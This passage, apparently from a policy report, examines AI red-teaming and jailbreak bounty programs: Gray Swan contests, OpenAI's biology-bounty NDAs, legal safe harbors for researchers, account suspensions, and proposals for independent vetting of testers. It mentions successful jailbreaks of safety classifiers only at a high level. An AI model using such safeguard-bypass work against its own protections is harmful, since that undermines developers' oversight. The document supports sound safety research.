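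Gray Swan's contests come closest to testing the skill, since participants attack AI models directly and get a score, but the score also partly reflects how much spare time they have. In the 2025 contest, the main leaderboards counted how many different combinations of model and forbidden behavior a person had broken, and settled ties by speed. Someone with a full-time job who spent the whole month on one very difficult target could have ranked below someone who broke dozens of easy ones.

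The 2025 rules banned automation too. Gray Swan now lets participants in its weekly challenges use AI tools to develop attacks, but they must submit every message by hand. Manual submission keeps the contest fair and limits the load on the models, but it excludes researchers whose main skill is building automated attacks. Amazon's student contest focused on automated attacks, and experts relied on them to break Anthropic's two-stage classifiers.

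A high score is no evidence that a person can be trusted with a restricted model. Gray Swan can skip vetting for its public contests because the models have safeguards and the tools are simulated, but it vets people for its private arenas, where a mistake could do more harm. Microsoft's ranking gives slightly more evidence, since the company's guests have at least reported serious flaws to it when they could have kept or sold them. This record of good conduct under Microsoft's rules is harder to fake than the written answers Anthropic scored for ethics in 2024, but a patient attacker could still build one.

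## Secrecy, legal protection and the dispute over invitation-only testing

Participants in private programs usually accept limits on discussing what they find. OpenAI's biology bounties have the broadest secrecy rule any of these developers has published. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that covers all prompts, model answers, findings and communications. OpenAI set these terms for GPT-5 in 2025, used the same wording for GPT-5.5, and still required an NDA for the continuing program in July 2026.

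### What participants may publish

Keeping the prompts and answers secret makes sense, since a working jailbreak for dangerous biology questions would help an attacker. But "findings" and "communications" cover much more. Read literally, the rule bars participants from saying publicly that they spent 40 hours on the challenge and failed, or that OpenAI wrongly rejected a successful jailbreak. OpenAI's announcements mention no end date and no exception for weaknesses it has fixed, though the agreement itself may be more detailed.

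The NDA could also affect other companies, because some jailbreaks work on several developers' models and a participant who found one might need OpenAI's permission before warning Google. In its public bounty, Anthropic promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organizations. In its old disclosure program, it asked them to send a separate report to every company affected.

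This comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because those two programs cover software flaws. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 forum post, Anthropic's private jailbreak bounty also requires an NDA. Comparing the public programs with each other is fairer.

| Program | What researchers keep confidential | When they may publish |
|---|---|---|
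| OpenAI biology bounties (private) | Prompts, answers, findings and communications | No date announced |
| OpenAI security bounty (public) | Details of the flaw | When OpenAI allows it, typically within 90 days |
| Anthropic security bounty (public) | The flaw's existence and details | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Google's general bounty (public) | The flaw, for a reasonable period | After reasonable advance notice |

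The 90-day figure for OpenAI comes from BestHub's summary of the 2023 rules, and the word "typically" means it is not guaranteed. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. But its policy sets no deadline for the written confirmation, so a researcher could wait a long time if a fix is slow.

Google relies more on withholding payment. Under its general rules from February 2025, it usually pays nothing for a flaw that a researcher publishes without reasonable notice or sells to a broker who has no interest in fixing it. The rules don't specify a number of days, but Google applies a 90-day deadline when it reports flaws to other companies, so a researcher might reasonably give Google the same.

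Under a November 2025 policy, OpenAI publishes CVE records for security flaws that outsiders report in its products. The policy covers technical flaws that could expose or corrupt data or disrupt a service, so a jailbreak that only produces a dangerous answer probably doesn't qualify.

### What a safe harbor can promise

A company that runs a bug bounty invites people to do things that its terms of service may forbid and that US law may let it sue them for. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) discusses two such laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without permission or exceed the permission they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them against people who bypass technical controls on copyrighted works.

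In a safe harbor, the company declares that good-faith research is authorized, waives any of its terms that conflict with this, and promises not to sue. Longpre and colleagues propose a template in which the company also promises that, if someone else sues the researcher, it will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

That last promise matters because a company can't give up another party's right to sue. Suppose the owner of the cooking chatbot rents the model from an AI developer and runs the chatbot on a third company's servers. The owner's safe harbor stops the owner from suing a researcher, but it doesn't bind the developer or the server company.

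GitHub has a partial solution. Before it gives an affected third party substantive details from a report, GitHub notifies the researcher and gets the third party to promise not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with the researcher's written permission.

GitHub promises not to report good-faith violations of its bounty policy to the police. But prosecutors can still bring charges on their own, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company's safe harbor protects against civil claims, not criminal charges. In some countries, knowingly getting a model to produce certain content, particularly images or video, is a crime even for a researcher.

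The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind prosecutors in other countries, and it defines such research as work on a "security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include testing whether a chatbot gives racist answers. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and was still waiting for it in January 2026.

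A promise not to sue also doesn't stop a company from suspending a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues know of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so the most. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator copied existing work. The artist lost hundreds of dollars because Midjourney gave no refunds. Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts.

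### Why security wording may not cover a jailbreak

The safe harbor in Anthropic's public bounty may not cover model testing. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for and report vulnerabilities in good faith and "in accordance with this Policy", but the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope and asks people to report them by email. Even if someone reports a jailbreak the way Anthropic asked, it isn't clear that the promise covers the work of finding it.

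AI developers seem unlikely to sue safety researchers. Longpre and colleagues give no example of a developer doing so. The closest case they mention is OpenAI's response to The New York Times' copyright lawsuit, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Losing an account is a more realistic danger for most researchers, and it can also end their other work with the model.

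Anthropic also reserves the right to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, because a promise is worth less if the company that made it can decide alone that it doesn't apply. HackerOne takes the same view in *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, which says the two sides should agree on what counts as good faith and turn to accepted best practice if they can't. It also says companies shouldn't withdraw protection retroactively.

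Anthropic's old disclosure program didn't fit this advice. Its HackerOne record shows the platform's standard safe harbor as enabled, but under Anthropic's own text the company kept "final and sole discretion" in judging good faith. A researcher in a dispute would have had to work out which applied.

### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbor for AI research. It covers good-faith tests of a model's behavior, including attempts to get around its safeguards. A company that adopts it agrees to treat this research as authorized, not to sue over it, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party brings a claim against them. The safe harbor applies only to systems the company owns or controls.

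HackerOne turns on its standard safe harbor by default for new programs, but customers have to opt in to its AI safe harbor. Once a customer adopts it, only HackerOne's staff can turn it off. Adopting it doesn't change a bounty's scope, so a company could protect people who look for jailbreaks and still pay them nothing.

HackerOne says the AI safe harbor follows several outside recommendations, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 proposal on how outsiders should report flaws in general-purpose AI.

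It is hard to find an AI developer that has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne's announcement names no adopters and mentions Anthropic only as a customer. In May 2026, the record of Anthropic's closed disclosure program showed the standard safe harbor, but the field for the AI safe harbor was blank. Both fields were blank in the record of Anthropic's public bounty.

The blank field for HackerOne's AI safe harbor doesn't prove that Anthropic refused to adopt it, and Anthropic's bounty policy contains its own promise not to sue. But HackerOne puts a badge on the page of any program that adopts a safe harbor, so a company that had adopted the AI one would have little reason to hide it. OpenAI and Google run their main bounties elsewhere and could copy the safe harbor's wording into their own rules, but there is no sign that either has.

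### The case against letting developers choose

Longpre and colleagues argue that developers who select their own testers can influence what the testers find. A company may favor people who share its views or know its staff. The researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programs, while people without connections sometimes never got a reply.

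Researchers who fear losing access may also choose milder subjects, or models that are safer to test. Longpre and colleagues found that most outside red-teaming focused on Meta's and OpenAI's models. Meta's were popular because researchers could download and test them without an account that the company could close, and OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and colleagues who do this work, and it leaves out anyone the risks had already deterred. The paper acknowledges both limits and says that the counterarguments need more attention. It covers models the public can already use. It welcomes invitations to test models before release but says they should not replace independent testing afterward.

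The objection also concerns selective publication. If ten companies ran private bounties and only the seven that found no serious jailbreaks published their results, readers would see seven successes out of seven, even though nobody had lied.

OpenAI's biology bounties are the clearest case of secrecy in invitation-only testing. OpenAI selects the participants, binds them to an NDA, and includes no results in its announcements. There is no evidence that OpenAI has hidden a bad result, but under these terms outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

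Anthropic fits this argument less well. It invited half of the people who applied in 2024, so participation wasn't limited to a small circle of insiders. It also published embarrassing results, including the universal jailbreak from its open challenge and the success of outside experts against a system that its bounty participants hadn't fully broken. The experts' success supports the claim that the choice of testers affects what they find, but Anthropic's decision to publish it counts against the claim that a developer will necessarily suppress such findings.

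However, Anthropic published all of this by choice. If its current participants are under an NDA, they couldn't correct omissions in its account. A developer's good record on publication is some reassurance, but it doesn't let outsiders check the next result.

Opening a bounty to everyone doesn't solve this either. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six reports when the post was written, and that recent rewards averaged $250. The post gives the starting date as July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced the bounty, so the program may have begun privately.

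The post's writer thinks the most likely reason for the low total is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also considers a lack of participants and overly strict judging. The total alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The writer suggests publishing real examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the dangerous details removed, which would at least let researchers see how strict the judging is.

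### Proposals for a different gatekeeper

Longpre and colleagues want developers to protect researchers' accounts as well as promise not to sue, and they suggest two ways to do it.

In the first, outside organizations would decide which researchers get access. They could be universities, nonprofits or members of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US program that shares computing resources with researchers. Each organization would receive its own API keys, so the developer could trace misuse to that organization, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

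The second approach deals with accounts after the developer's systems flag them:

1. Before starting, researchers register their names, institution, API key, subject and timetable.
2. If the developer's systems flag an account, its staff look for a registration. Without one, they can suspend the account.
3. If there is a registration, they check that the researcher belongs to a recognized institution, that the activity matches the plan, and that the researcher has followed the disclosure rules.
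4. A researcher who still loses access can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and gets a decision within a fixed period such as 30 days.

Either system would make it harder for a developer to shut out a critic, but both give a lot of weight to institutions. The Melbourne lawyer who did best on Gray Swan's original Arena might fail the third step. An organization that has to answer for misuse also has good reason to turn down people it doesn't know. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could work with only a few partners or exclude the most critical ones.

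If a university chose the testers, access would still depend on someone's approval, but a university has much less reason than a developer to want a weakness to stay hidden.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests a way to assess applicants that would suit people without an institution or a track record. Applicants would try out their methods in a test environment and explain their approach, and a language model might grade the attempts. This would be better evidence of skill than the written answers Anthropic had Claude score in 2024, because applicants would have to do the work instead of describing it. The developer would still learn little about whether to trust them with anything dangerous.

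### Feedback, dangerous information and misuse

Developers have several reasons to keep testing private. Anthropic's stated reason is timely feedback. Its 2024 program brought in only about two reports a day, which a small team can handle, but an open program might have brought in far more. GitHub and Google had to restrict public programs in 2026 because they received too many bad reports.

Those floods consisted of reports about software flaws, though, which often take an engineer some time to check. A developer can test a universal jailbreak automatically against a fixed list of questions, as Anthropic did in its open challenge, where anyone could get a quick verdict from the grader. Automated grading makes mistakes. In 2024 some participants scored well with harmless material, so people still need to review the best attempts. But that is much less work than reading every report, which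 weakens the argument about feedback for this kind of jailbreak.

A better reason for secrecy is that the information itself can be dangerous. Longpre and colleagues would judge researchers by their conduct, and anyone who broke the rules would lose protection. That works well for a study of political bias but less well for a jailbreak that reveals how to make a weapon, because punishing the person who published it doesn't make the information secret again.

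Their model rules require confidentiality, usually for 90 days after a report, or for longer if publication would be illegal. Ninety days is a reasonable time to repair a website, but it may be too short to fix a jailbreak if the developer can block one version without blocking similar ones.

Still, this is an argument for keeping methods secret, which a developer can do while publishing how many people took part, how long they worked and how many succeeded. Anthropic released such figures for its 2024 program. Reporting a success would reveal that a jailbreak exists, but attackers probably assume that already.

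Developers have good reason to vet people who receive a restricted model or free credits, because some may misuse them. Anthropic tightened its participants' access partly because of misuse. This reason is much weaker for OpenAI's biology bounties, which test products that anyone can use.

Under a broad safe harbor, attackers might also claim to be researchers when a developer catches them. Requiring researchers to register in advance would help, because an attacker would have to name an institution and describe a plan before doing anything suspicious. But a patient attacker with a university job could still do both.

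### What developers have changed since 2024

OpenAI made the first change before the 2024 paper was published. After reading an early draft in January 2024, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest any developer had come to a full legal safe harbor but found its limits unclear. The word "academic", for instance, could exclude a hobbyist doing the same work.

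In a March 2024 open letter, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked the whole industry for this kind of protection, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

Since then, developers have given outsiders more ways to report problems, though OpenAI's and Google's public bounties still exclude jailbreaks. Google's general bounty rules from February 2025 contain no promise not to sue researchers, and they require testing to comply with the law.

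Anthropic has opened up its testing the most, through its 2025 challenge and its public security bounty. It also set up a form for reporting universal jailbreaks. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, the form included a test question about biological weapons and promised a reply within seven days if the jailbreak worked, but did not offer payment.

Anthropic's legal terms have changed less. Longpre and colleagues criticized the company in 2024 for reserving the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, and it kept that condition in the public bounty policy it issued in May 2026. When HackerOne launched its AI safe harbor in January 2026, CyberScoop asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment, and neither replied before publication.
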